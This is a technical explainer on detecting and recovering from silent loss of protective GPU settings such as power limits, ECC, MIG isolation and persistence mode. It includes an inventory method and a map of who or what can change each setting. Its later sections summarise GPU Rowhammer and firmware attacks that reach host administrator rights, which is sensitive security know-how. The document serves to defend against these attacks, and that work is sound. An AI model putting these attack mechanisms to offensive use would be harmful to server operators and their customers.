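# Detecting and recovering from silent loss of safety-relevant settings in AI hardware

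## What safety-relevant settings are and how they can be lost unnoticed

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications of large matrices, far faster than an ordinary processor can. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Each accelerator has its own memory, and several usually share one server. The server's ordinary processor runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. Engineers call that processor and its software the host.

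Much of an accelerator's behaviour depends on settings that an administrator can change, such as how much power the chip may draw, whether its memory corrects errors, and which programs may share it. Some of these settings are protections, and the hardware still works without them. Silent loss occurs when a protective setting no longer has its intended value and nothing in normal operation reports the change.

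### One setting, from command to hardware

A power limit is a good example of a safety-relevant setting. *Benchmark-based Study of CPU/GPU Power-Related Features through JAX and TensorFlow* (2025) explains that power limits are imposed to keep a data centre within its power budget and to prevent overheating.

An administrator can set an NVIDIA GPU's power limit with a command such as `nvidia-smi --power-limit 500`, where the number is in watts. According to NVIDIA's manual for the tool, much of its functionality comes from NVML, a programming library that other programs can also call. NVIDIA's *Device Commands* describes the library function that sets the limit. The function takes the value in milliwatts, so 500 W becomes 500,000. It requires administrator rights and returns an error if the value is outside the range the board allows.

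The request then reaches the driver, the host operating system's software for controlling the accelerator. On NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation, one part of the driver runs on the host and the other on a small processor inside the GPU, according to the NVIDIA text quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The second part is firmware, meaning software that runs on the device's own controllers, below the operating system. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* lists initialisation and management among the tasks this firmware can take over from the host. An administrator who sets a limit therefore relies on at least three layers of software to pass it on correctly.

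At the lowest level, a setting is held in a configuration register, a small storage location in the chip whose bits control how the hardware behaves. In a Linux kernel patch for Intel GPUs, for example, the register that holds the power limit's parameters is called GT0_PACKAGE_RAPL_LIMIT. One group of its bits encodes the length of time over which the chip averages its power. Intel's Linux driver has to convert this value to and from a compact form, 1.x multiplied by a power of two.

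The physical effect follows from the register. Linux kernel documentation for Intel's Xe graphics gives the rule: if power averaged over a window, typically of some seconds, exceeds the limit, the chip's power controller lowers the operating frequency. *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025) describes a similar response on NVIDIA's GH200, a package that joins a CPU and a GPU. A lower frequency means less power because the two are tied by the approximate relation

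P = C × V² × F

where C is the electrical capacitance that the chip switches, V the voltage and F the clock frequency.

On those Intel cards, a power limit that reads 0 means the limit is off, not that no power is allowed. One wrong value is therefore enough to remove the protection, and the card keeps working.

### What makes a setting safety-relevant

A modern memory controller can have tens of thousands of registers, and a large processor more than a million, according to *Functional Safety for Control and Status Registers* (2024), an Electronic Design article by an engineer at the register-tool vendor Arteris. Most registers have nothing to do with safety. Engineers can't monitor them all with equal care, so they need a rule for identifying the ones that affect safety.

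A safety-relevant setting is a configurable value whose change can remove a protection or let the device operate outside its safe limits, regardless of what the setting is called or where the chip stores it.

As a result, the same setting can be safety-relevant at one site and not at another. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* that large cloud operators often provision less power than the sum of their machines' rated maxima, and rely on caps to throttle the rare peaks. At such a site, the cap keeps those peaks from overloading the supply. A laboratory with ample supply and cooling might set an identical cap to save on electricity, and losing it there would only raise the bill. An assessor therefore has to find out what depends on each setting at a given site, which the device's manual cannot show.

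Fan speed settings protect the GPU from overheating, though they can look like a preference about noise or efficiency. When software sets a fan speed manually through NVML, the fan is no longer under automatic control, and NVIDIA warns that too low a speed can burn the GPU.

Two other safety-relevant settings are memory error correction (ECC) and memory isolation. ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. Memory isolation prevents one program or customer from reading or altering another's memory.

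Settings differ from the three other things that an accelerator holds:

- Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learned in training.
- Input data is what the user sends to be processed.
- Program code is the list of operations to carry out.

A fault in any of these can produce a wrong answer, but a lost setting may leave every answer correct. If ECC is turned off, for example, the harm comes only when a memory bit later flips and nothing repairs it. Tests that protect a model therefore don't protect its settings. A checksum over the weights will pass regardless of the power limit. Much of the research on hardware faults in accelerators concerns weights and computed results, so applying its findings to settings requires a further argument.

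### Where settings are stored and what can watch them

Volatile storage loses its contents when power goes off or software clears it, while non-volatile storage keeps them. NVIDIA's *Configuration* distinguishes settings in non-volatile memory on the board from settings in the driver's working data, which last only until the driver releases the GPU. NVIDIA's *Driver Persistence* (2024) puts ECC mode in the first group and the software power limit in the second. An administrator who sets both can therefore lose the power limit but keep ECC mode when the driver releases the GPU.

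A management controller or a watchdog might detect the loss of a setting. A management controller is a small, separate computer on the server board that can monitor and configure hardware independently of the host. A watchdog is a timer or monitor that acts when an expected signal is late, missing or wrong. The signal is often a heartbeat, which a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running.

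Monitoring the settings themselves requires readback and a reference copy. Readback means reading a setting from the hardware to compare it with the intended value. The reference copy is the protected record of that value.

NVIDIA's data-centre management tool, DCGM, displays a "target" column, with the values that someone requested, beside a "current" column, with the values that the GPU has now. The target column can serve as a reference copy, but a weak one. NVIDIA states that the target values exist only in the memory of the running management process, so restarting that process erases them.

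Reading back a limit and measuring what it controls are separate checks. For AMD GPUs, *GPU Power/Thermal Controls and Monitoring* in the Linux kernel documentation lists `power1_cap` for the selected limit and `power1_average` for the power the chip is using. A monitoring screen that plots only `power1_average` can look normal with no limit in place.

### Stopping, reporting an error, and silent loss

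When something goes wrong with an accelerator or its settings, the operator may meet any of three situations.

The device may stop working. NVML has an error code for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", meaning the host can no longer reach it. Jobs fail and users complain, so the operator soon finds out. The downtime is expensive, but a stopped accelerator does not draw excess power or expose anyone's memory through a missing protection.

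Or the device may keep running and report an error. Electronic Design describes several ways to build this into registers. The simplest adds a parity bit to each byte, so that a single flipped bit makes the parity check fail. A stronger method keeps two copies of the register and compares them. With three copies, the hardware can take a majority vote and continue with the right value. Each method raises a flag that software can poll, or triggers an interrupt, so the information is available even if nobody reads the flag.

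In the remaining case, the device keeps running without a protection and gives no sign of it. Only this case is silent loss. The register checks just described help with accidental bit flips but not when a driver restores a factory default. The restore is an ordinary write, so the parity bit matches the new value, both copies agree, and all three votes are the same, even though the administrator wanted a different value.

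Public evidence of silent loss is patchy, as two reports about power limits illustrate. Limonciello (2025), in *Restore cached power limit and custom clocks*, reported that AMD's Linux driver did not restore a user's custom power limit after the computer suspended and woke again, although the driver still had the number in its cache. That claim was too broad. Lazar (2025), in *Adjustment to power limit setting*, reviewed a correction he had prompted and noted that other code in the driver already restored the limit, except for one type of limit on one family of chips, Van Gogh. An AMD engineer working on this code had therefore misjudged whether the setting survived, and an administrator relying on a manual would probably find it harder to tell.

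The second report is an anecdote from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Unable to change power limit with nvidia-smi*. A laptop owner wrote that the GPU's power limit dropped from 115 W to 45 W after the GPU overheated and stayed there until a reboot, with no message in the system logs. Lowering the limit did not remove any protection, but the report suggests that a power limit can change substantially without leaving a log entry.

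### An imagined server

Later sections use one imagined server as a running example. All of its values are illustrative:

- It has eight accelerators.
- Memory error correction is on.
- Each accelerator has a power limit of 500 W, which the administrator set in place of a 700 W default.
- Memory isolation is on.
- A program on the host sends a heartbeat to a watchdog every second. It runs on the host's own processor and does not open the accelerators.

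The power figures have a real counterpart at the computing centre where Ma and colleagues work, which sets the power limit on its NVIDIA H200 nodes to 600 W instead of the board's default of 700 W.

Suppose the last job of the evening finishes on a machine where nobody has turned on persistence mode, an option that keeps the driver from releasing an idle GPU. With no program using the accelerators, the driver releases them and discards its volatile state. When a new job starts at six in the morning, the driver initialises the accelerators again, and each one starts with the 700 W default. This is ordinary behaviour on a badly configured machine. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page warns that power settings reset between program runs unless the administrator turns on persistence mode.

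| | Evening | Next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | every second | every second |
| Error messages | none | none |
| Power limit per accelerator | 500 W | 700 W |
| Power draw in a light job | about 200 W | about 200 W |
| Power draw in a heavy job | about 500 W | up to 700 W |

The heartbeat continues without interruption because it only shows that one program on the host is running, and that program has no connection with the power limit. The eight accelerators together can now draw 5,600 W instead of 4,000 W. If someone sized the power supply or the cooling for 4,000 W, there is no longer a safety margin.

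Whether the change shows up in power readings depends on the workload, because a cap has an effect only when the chip would otherwise exceed it. Ma and colleagues ran language models of about 4 billion parameters on a single H200 and measured the phase in which a model produces its answer token by token. For single requests, and for batches with short answers, the GPU drew between 147 and 292 W, and throughput changed by less than 3% as they varied the cap from 280 to 700 W. They were studying energy savings with the caps in force, not lost settings, but their results suggest that under a similar load, the imagined server would show about the same power draw and throughput with a 500 W limit as with a 700 W limit.

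Heavy computation would expose the difference. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100 and H200 GPUs running large matrix multiplications under caps from 200 to 700 W consistently drew all the power they were allowed. Between 500 and 700 W, each additional 100 W increased performance by about 10%. Users of the imagined server would therefore first notice the lost limit when their jobs finished sooner, and few would report that as a problem.

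Conversely, a power draw above the limit does not prove that the setting has been lost. In a test that mostly moved data to and from memory, Ujeniya and colleagues found the H200 drawing around 250 W with a 200 W cap in place. This is likely because the memory alone can use roughly 220 W in that test and the cap does not reduce the memory's clock speed, so slowing the rest of the chip cannot bring the total down to 200 W.

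## Listing the settings and finding out when each one resets

The imagined server lost its power limits overnight because the driver keeps them only while something is using the accelerators. NVIDIA documents this behavior, so an engineer could have predicted the loss before the server went into service. Predicting such losses for every protection requires an inventory of the safety-relevant settings on each machine, the value each should have, and the events that reset it. Later checks all depend on this inventory for the correct values.

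### What goes on the list

Going through the settings in four groups makes it harder to leave one out. The data integrity group is mainly memory error correction. The physical limits group includes the power limit, clock speeds, fan speed, and the temperatures at which the chip slows down or shuts off.

Isolation and access settings control who can use an accelerator and what they can reach. On NVIDIA GPUs, they include Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into isolated partitions, and compute mode, which sets whether several programs can use the GPU at once. They also include debug locks, which close the test interfaces engineers can use to read or alter a chip's internals, and confidential-computing mode, in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from whoever runs the host.

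The last group is limits set by policy, regardless of what the chip can withstand. NVIDIA gives a site-wide power cap as a typical use of its configuration tool. Server makers impose limits too. According to Dell, its PowerEdge T360 and R360 servers limit the NVIDIA A2 GPU's power to suit what is available in those machines. NVIDIA's standard power test therefore fails on a healthy A2 in these servers until the operator lowers the test's target to 40 W. An inventory copied from another server model would have the wrong intended value for that GPU. Contracts or regulators could also impose limits, which need an entry in the inventory if a setting on the device enforces them.

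For each setting, the engineer records:

- the intended value and the default
- where the device or host stores the value
- how long the value lasts
- who may change it
- what happens if it is lost
- how to read the actual value.

The default matters because most resets restore it. According to NVIDIA, ECC is usually on by default, and compute mode has no restrictions by default. So a reset to defaults will usually leave ECC on but remove any restriction on sharing the GPU. An engineer short of time should start with the settings whose default is less protective than the intended value.

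The inventory should name the accounts and services that can change each setting on the actual machine, because an administrator may have changed the default permissions described in the manual. NVIDIA requires administrator rights for the library functions that change a GPU's state, but an administrator can use one of those functions to open certain others to ordinary users. That permission lasts until the driver is unloaded. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* likewise explains that creating and destroying MIG partitions requires administrator rights by default, and that an administrator can delegate the task.

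Each entry also has to identify the right accelerator. GPU numbering can change between reboots, and GPUs on the same board may share a serial number, so NVIDIA recommends using the GPU's unique identifier (UUID) or its address on the PCI bus. Recording both makes sense because the UUID belongs to the GPU, while the address depends on where the board sits in the server. If a technician replaces a board, the new one comes with its own stored settings, so its ECC mode may differ from the old one's.

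### How long each setting lasts

NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* sorts the state that its driver manages into three lifetimes. The list covers common cases and is not exhaustive.

| Lifetime | When it ends | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU initialisation | The driver releases the GPU, typically after the last program using it exits | Software power limit, application clocks, compute mode, persistence mode |
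| Kernel driver | The driver unloads, usually at shutdown but also at a GPU reset or driver installation | Records of past processes |
| GPU board | Someone changes the value | ECC mode, GPU operation mode |

NVIDIA calls the board's non-volatile memory the InfoROM.

A GPU can lose its power limit even while the operating system lists the driver as loaded. NVIDIA warns in the reference for its programming library that the limit does not survive reboots or driver unloads. The phrase "driver unload" can mislead, because the driver can release one GPU while it stays loaded and manages others. On a server with eight accelerators, an idle one could lose its limit while the seven busy ones keep theirs.

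How long a setting lasts also depends on the operating system. Compute mode returns to its default at every reboot under Linux but persists under Windows. Windows keeps the driver running from startup to shutdown, so a GPU keeps its settings when idle, although NVIDIA notes that a driver reload still resets them.

MIG needs two entries, one for MIG mode and one for the partitions. On GPUs of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, such as the A100, NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* explains that a status bit in the InfoROM preserves MIG mode across reboots. OpenMetal's *Managing MIG Devices and Automating Lifecycle Operations*, a hosting company's guide, warns that a restart erases the partitions unless a script recreates them. A check of MIG mode alone would therefore pass on a GPU that has no partitions.

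Operators would probably notice missing partitions quickly, because jobs that request one would not get it. The loss of MIG mode itself could be less obvious. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes a component that assigns NVIDIA GPUs to jobs in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. When this component manages the partitions and finds MIG mode off on an Ampere GPU, it allocates the whole GPU and offers no partitions. A job that requests only a GPU could then run normally on hardware that the operator meant to divide. Newer GPUs need their own entries, because NVIDIA's statement that MIG mode survives a reboot covers only Ampere, and *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes the mode on Hopper and later generations as turning on when a job needs it.

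Documentation does not answer every question. NVIDIA describes a function for changing temperature thresholds, for example, but gives no lifetime for the new value. An engineer can find out by experiment:

1. Choose a value that is safe but differs from the default, set it, and read it back.
2. Close every program that uses the GPU, wait, and read the value again.
3. Repeat the reading after a driver reload, a GPU reset, a reboot and a full power-off, setting the value again whenever it has changed.

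Monitoring tools must be closed for the idle test because a tool that holds the GPU open stops the driver from releasing it. The same procedure works for confidential-computing mode and debug locks if the maker provides a way to read them. The inventory should list a setting's lifetime as unknown until someone has run the test.

### Persistence mode

On Linux, a program connects to an NVIDIA GPU by opening its device file, an entry in the file system that gives access to the hardware. The GPU counts as in use while at least one program has that file open. Persistence mode keeps the driver from releasing the GPU after the last program closes the file.

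Persistence mode has two versions. The older one is a feature of the kernel driver, and NVIDIA's *Persistence Mode (Legacy)* describes it as near the end of its life. The replacement, which NVIDIA (2026) still documents, is a background program called the NVIDIA Persistence Daemon. The daemon opens the device files and then sleeps. It does no work on the GPU but counts as a user, so the number of users never falls to zero.

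Administrators can turn on either version with `nvidia-smi -pm 1`. The command uses the daemon if it is running and the older feature otherwise, so a successful command does not show which one is in use.

NVIDIA states that persistence mode returns to "Disabled" after every reboot, so it has to be turned on again each time. NVIDIA's driver package includes sample scripts for starting the daemon at boot, but NVIDIA explains that the installer neither unpacks nor runs them, because Linux systems differ too much in how they start programs. Some distributions may set this up themselves, so the administrator has to check. On the imagined server, persistence mode is itself safety-relevant, because losing it lets the power limit lapse the next time the accelerators go idle.

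Even with persistence mode on, the server would lose its power limits at a reboot or driver reload. Recovery includes restoring them after either event.

Other programs can have the same effect by accident. Suppose a monitoring agent keeps the device files of all eight GPUs open. The power limits then survive idle periods even with persistence mode off, so operators assume the limits are permanent. When someone stops the agent to upgrade it while the GPUs are idle, all eight limits return to 700 W. The inventory should therefore record what is keeping each GPU initialised.

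When the driver initialises a GPU, it first has to scrub the ECC-protected memory, which NVIDIA says takes one to three seconds per GPU. A GPU that is already initialised skips this step, so if jobs on a machine regularly start with that delay, the driver is probably releasing the GPUs between jobs and resetting their volatile settings.

### Current and pending values

Some changes take effect only after a reboot. NVIDIA's command-line tool therefore shows two values for ECC mode, and an engineer has to read both. The current value is the mode the GPU is using now, and the pending value is the mode it will use after the next reboot.

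| Current ECC | Pending ECC | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Protected now and after a reboot |
| On | Off | Protected now, but the next reboot removes the protection |
| Off | On | Unprotected until the next reboot |
| Off | Off | Unprotected |

A mismatch between the current and pending values can last for months. For example, an engineer might turn ECC off in March to run a benchmark, then forget about it and never reboot. The current value stays on until June, when a colleague reboots the server for an unrelated update and the protection disappears. Anyone who searches June's command history for the cause won't find it, because the command was run in March. Checking the pending value in March would have caught the problem before it did any harm.

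MIG mode and DRAM encryption, which encrypts the accelerator's memory, also have current and pending values. According to NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, a command to turn on MIG mode fails if another process is using the GPU, and the mode remains pending. The tool prints a warning, which a person would see but a setup script might ignore. The `--error-on-warning` option makes the command return an error code in such cases.

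Power limits also come in pairs, but the two values mean something different. For modules that combine a GPU and a CPU, the manual distinguishes the limit software requested from the limit the hardware enforces, which is the lowest of several limits. An enforced limit below the requested one may therefore be normal. For the GPU's own power limit, the manual defines "current" as the value software requested and "requested" as the value in force. These descriptions look swapped, so it is safest to record both numbers and test which one changes when another limit takes over.

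Temperature limits pose a similar problem. Some NVIDIA GPUs report how many degrees remain before the maximum operating temperature and give their thresholds on the same scale, while others report ordinary temperatures. The inventory has to record which scale the intended value uses, or a later comparison will be meaningless.

Summaries can hide differences between accelerators. When the GPUs in a group have different values for a setting, NVIDIA's data-centre tool prints asterisks instead of a value. In NVIDIA's example, the summary for two GPUs shows asterisks for ECC mode, and only the detailed listing shows that one has ECC disabled and the other has it enabled. The inventory should therefore use separate readings from each GPU. For scripts that collect these readings, NVIDIA recommends the programming library over the command-line tool, because the tool's output format may change between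 driver versions.

An indirect reading can sometimes confirm a direct one. On GPUs where ECC takes up part of the memory, turning it on reduces the reported total by several percent. If such a GPU reports ECC as on but shows its full memory, one of the two readings is wrong.

### The inventory for the imagined server

The tables below assume that the imagined server follows NVIDIA's documented rules and uses MIG for memory isolation, with MIG behaving as it does on Ampere GPUs. The administrator has now turned on persistence mode. Each GPU has two partitions, a number also chosen for illustration. The server does not use confidential computing. If it did, that mode would need its own row, and `nvidia-smi conf-compute` would be the first command to try for reading it.

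| Setting | Intended value | Default | Storage place | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC mode | On, current and pending | Usually on | InfoROM | Someone changes it |
| Power limit | 500 W | 700 W | Driver's working data | The driver releases the GPU |
| Temperature thresholds | Maker's values | Maker's values | Unknown | Unknown, needs a test |
| MIG mode | On, current and pending | Off | InfoROM | Someone changes it |
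| MIG partitions | Two per GPU | None | Unknown | Restart, or sooner if someone removes them |
| Persistence mode | On | Off | Driver's working data | Reboot, or the daemon stops |
| Debug lock | Locked | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, needs a test |

| Setting | Who may change it | Consequence of loss | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC mode | Administrator | Nothing repairs flipped memory bits | Current and pending ECC fields |
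| Power limit | Administrator | Up to 1,600 W more than the server's 4,000 W budget | Requested and enforced limits |
| Temperature thresholds | Administrator | The chip may run too hot before it slows down | Temperature fields, with the scale noted |
| MIG mode | Administrator | Jobs may receive a whole GPU instead of a partition | Current and pending MIG fields |
| MIG partitions | Administrator, or users with delegated rights | Jobs fail, or run in partitions of the wrong size | List of MIG devices on each GPU |
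| Persistence mode | Administrator | The power limit lapses when the GPU goes idle | Persistence mode field, and whether the daemon is running |
| Debug lock | Unknown | Someone may be able to read or alter the chip's internals | Ask the maker |

The unknowns should stay in the table as a list of what to ask the maker or test. Among the entries with known lifetimes, the power limit needs the most frequent checks because it has a short lifetime, its default is less protective than its intended value, and a change can't be noticed under a light workload. ECC mode needs fewer checks, but someone should read its pending value before every planned reboot.

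### Two cases in which a setting did not hold

A value can also be wrong because the original request never took effect. Two vendors have documented cases of this kind.

Alibaba Cloud's *What do I do if Persistence Mode that I enabled does not take effect*, a support notice last updated in December 2024, covers rented Linux machines with version 535 or later of NVIDIA's data-centre driver. After a customer turns on persistence mode with `nvidia-smi -pm 1` and restarts the machine, persistence mode may be off, and the ECC and MIG settings may not have taken effect. Alibaba Cloud attributes all three problems to an incompatibility between the driver and the machine. If the system log contains a message that the older persistence mode is deprecated, Alibaba Cloud recommends using the persistence daemon.

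That explanation is only partly convincing. NVIDIA documents that persistence mode turns itself off at every reboot on any Linux machine, so an incompatibility isn't needed to explain this symptom. The ECC and MIG failures are harder to account for, because both settings should survive a restart once they are stored in the InfoROM, and Alibaba Cloud gives no detail about how they fail. The notice also expands ECC as "elastic compute container", apparently by mistake, which is another reason to treat its diagnosis with caution. The log message concerns persistence mode, so a customer could not learn from it that error correction was off.

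The other case has a clearer mechanism. It concerns virtual machines that use a virtual GPU (vGPU) to access a physical one. In a known-issue notice, NVIDIA warns that changing the ECC setting inside such a machine and rebooting may have no effect. On a physical machine, the InfoROM stores ECC mode. Inside the virtual machine, the command that changes the mode instead writes an option called `RMGuestECCState` to a Linux configuration file, `/etc/modprobe.d/nvidia.conf`, which the driver reads when it loads. If another file in that directory contains a certain NVIDIA keyword, the driver may ignore the option.

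The workaround is to move the conflicting entry into `nvidia.conf` and reboot. NVIDIA lists the issue as open. An administrator who ran the command to turn on ECC in such a machine could easily believe it was working, because the command wrote the option and the machine rebooted normally. Only a reading after the reboot would show that it wasn't. The storage column of an inventory therefore needs separate entries for physical and virtual machines, even when they use the same GPU and command.

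Neither company says how many machines were affected, so these cases cannot show how often accelerators run with wrong settings. An operator can measure this on its own machines by reading every setting in the inventory and counting the mismatches. For example, if 6 of 400 GPUs have the wrong power limit, the rate is 1.5% at that moment. Counting losses per reboot would show whether restarts cause them.

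An operator has to make either count before correcting any settings. NVIDIA says its data-centre tool can automatically restore a setting to its target after a GPU reset. This is useful for protection, but an operator who takes readings only after the tool has restored the settings will find almost no errors, however often the settings are being lost.

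## Finding every route by which a setting can be changed

In the imagined server's inventory, the column for who may change a setting mostly contains "Administrator". That identifies who has permission to use the official command, but leaves out everything else that can change the setting, such as a second computer on the server board or a memory fault. An engineer therefore needs a map of writers, which lists everything that could change each setting.

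### Tracing the routes

The easiest way to map the routes is to start where the hardware stores the setting and work outwards. The engineer identifies which processors can write to that location, what software runs on each of them, and who controls that software. For each route, the engineer then records the access it requires, the trace a write leaves, and whether a watchdog on the host could detect the write.

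Some routes are indirect. Someone who can edit the boot script that sets power limits can change them at the next reboot without sending a command to an accelerator. A program that can't change the limit may still be able to crash the GPU, and the reset that follows restores the default limit.

The hypothetical server's current watchdog only checks for a heartbeat, so it would not detect any of these writes. The table below assumes a better watchdog that runs on the host and also reads the settings through the driver at regular intervals. It would miss the write itself but detect the new value at its next reading, as long as the driver reports it correctly. The entries are general rules, and each needs to be checked on the actual server.

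| Writer | Access needed | Trace left | Could a host-side watchdog notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Administrator rights, or a function that an administrator has opened to users | Job records, perhaps command history | Yes, at the next reading |
| Driver | None for its automatic resets; administrator rights to replace it | Often nothing for a reset to default | Yes, unless someone has tampered with the driver |
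| Hypervisor | Administrator rights on the physical machine | The hypervisor's own log | From inside a virtual machine, only if the hypervisor passes on the real value |
| Device firmware | A firmware update, or a flaw in the firmware | A new version number, or nothing | Only if the firmware reports the real value |
| Management controller | An account on the controller, or a flaw in it | The controller's own log | Possibly, but the host's logs will not explain the change |
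| Network processor with memory access | Control of that processor, with memory protections off or weak | Possibly none on the host | Not reliably, because the processor may be able to alter the watchdog itself |
| Person with physical access | Entry to the room and the case | Door records, a changed serial number | Not while the host is off |

The boundary between an application and the driver matters most. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that application code on an NVIDIA GPU has the lowest privileges and works within memory limits set by the driver, which also keeps processes apart. The paper counts a party as privileged if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as reach any GPU memory or issue control commands. This test is useful for the map because anyone who meets it can probably change most of the settings in the inventory.

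A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. A customer using a virtual machine sees only the hardware that the hypervisor presents. The customer's watchdog therefore can't check the physical machine's settings independently, so the provider has to run that check.

Management controllers are hard to clean after an attack. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, describes attacks it discovered in 2019 and named Cloudborne, in which an attacker implants malicious code in the controller's firmware. The code survives a reinstallation of the host's operating system and the machine's transfer to the provider's next customer, so wiping the host doesn't remove this route for changing settings.

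Some servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network processor with its own operating system that takes over networking and security work from the host. Many such devices can read and write the host's memory without going through the host's processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Lyakhov, in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, describes how he bypassed the check on startup software in an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU and then used the DPU to attack the host's memory. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus security service runs on BlueField processors and monitors workloads by analysing memory. The map should therefore show that a DPU can both monitor workloads and write to the host's memory.

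People with physical access to hardware can remove even limits that the maker meant to be permanent. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* and other reports from late 2026 describe people doing this to GPU limits that firmware and factory-set fuses enforced.

### Accidents, uncoordinated changes and attacks

The choice of check depends on why a setting might change as well as who can write to it, because a check that catches an accidental change may miss one made by a colleague's script.

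| Check | Accidental upset | Legitimate but uncoordinated write | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | No help | No help, because the writer has permission | Help until the attacker gains the rights |
| Parity bit or duplicate register | Catches most single flips | Misses it | Misses an ordinary write |
| Readback against a reference copy | Catches it | Catches it, unless the writer also updated the reference copy | Misses it if the attacker controls the driver or the reference copy |
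| Change log | Shows no command | Usually identifies the writer | The attacker may avoid or erase it |

An accidental upset occurs when a physical cause, such as radiation or an electrical disturbance, flips a bit. Permissions can't prevent this because nobody issues a command. A lock bit can't prevent it either, because all it does, once set, is block writes to a register. But an upset is very unlikely to change the reference copy to match.

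Uncoordinated writes happen when people and programs change settings during normal work. For example, an engineer's benchmark script might raise the imagined server's limits to 700 W and exit without putting them back. Or a management tool might still have 700 W as its target after another team lowers the limits to 500 W, and set them back to 700 W at the next GPU reset. In both cases, the program has permission to change the limits and the hardware is working properly. The overnight loss of the power limits also belongs in this class, since the driver did what NVIDIA's documentation describes.

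These are probably the most common causes of a lost power limit, although nobody seems to have published a count. They are also the easiest to reduce, by making one tool responsible for each setting and requiring every other script to use that tool to change it.

An attacker can interfere with the check as well as the setting. Someone who controls the driver could raise a power limit to 700 W and make every reading return 500 W. An attacker could also crash the monitoring software. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes readings such as temperature, power draw and errors for monitoring systems to collect. The flaw let anyone who could reach the program over the network crash it without logging in.

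The security company Lava, which found the flaw, counted more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet. Those servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, and hundreds of the exporters had the flaw. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 on a ten-point severity scale and published a bulletin in July 2026. Crashing the exporter changes no setting, but a later change could go unnoticed while the exporter is down. A monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when readings are missing.

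### What the GPU Rowhammer attacks depended on

Rowhammer attacks combine two of these classes, because the attacker deliberately causes a physical upset. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Accessing some rows rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. To attack a GPU this way, the attacker needs only permission to run programs on it.

Four papers published in 2026 show what such an attacker can do. Their attacks corrupted page tables, the records that determine which physical memory a program can reach, and did not change a power limit or an ECC mode. They still matter for settings because three of the four needed ECC to be off, and because an attacker who succeeds can take control of the host or its memory. An attacker with administrator rights can change any setting an administrator can.

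In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues produced bit flips on 16 of 17 NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards from the Ampere generation and on none of eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. Those 16 cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte of tested memory. A full attack, run 100 times on one A6000 with ECC off, gave an ordinary user access to all of the GPU's memory and all of the host's. The attack took 63.2 seconds on average, not counting the earlier search for weak spots in the memory.

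Reaching the host's memory in this way also required a second protection, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), to be off. The IOMMU is host hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings, the options a computer reads before its operating system starts.

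*GeForge*, from another team, had a similar result. According to Wan's slides, it also produced bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and needed only one to gain unrestricted access to GPU memory. With no IOMMU in place, it reached the host's memory and obtained administrator rights.

Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach attack worked with the IOMMU on. They report real bit flips on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. They also ran the final stage, which attacks the driver, on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but simulated the flips because they had observed no real ones there.

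GPUBreach got past the IOMMU because the GPU and the driver exchange messages through shared memory, which the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to. Normally, only privileged parts of the GPU write those messages, and the driver used them without checking them. Once the attacker controlled the GPU's memory access, they wrote false messages that made the driver overwrite memory the GPU couldn't reach. This gave the attacker administrator rights on the host.

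The IOMMU was working correctly throughout. The weakness was in the driver, so a watchdog that read the IOMMU's setting would have found it on. The map therefore has to include software that acts on a device's messages as well as devices that can write to memory directly.

In the GPUBreach tests, ECC was the more effective protection. *GPUBreach* lists the attack as not applicable with ECC on, but warns that attackers might get past it by flipping several bits at once. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that this was possible. In each 16-byte block, ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but may "correct" three flipped bits to the wrong value. The new attack caused up to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer. Across four card models with ECC off, the team found 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three.

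| Attack | Cards with real bit flips | ECC during the full attack | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000, none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada | Off | Off | Access to all GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Administrator rights on the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Administrator rights on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On (A6000 only) | On | Higher privileges despite ECC |

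GPUThor tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards gave no option to turn it on. In that test, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. After detecting each error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data, and then became unusable until it was reset.

ECC still has value against this attack, partly because the GPU counts the errors it corrects, and even an ordinary user can read the counter. An unexplained rise is a reason to check which jobs were running. With ECC off, the GPU has no corrections to count, so losing this setting removes both a protection and a warning sign.

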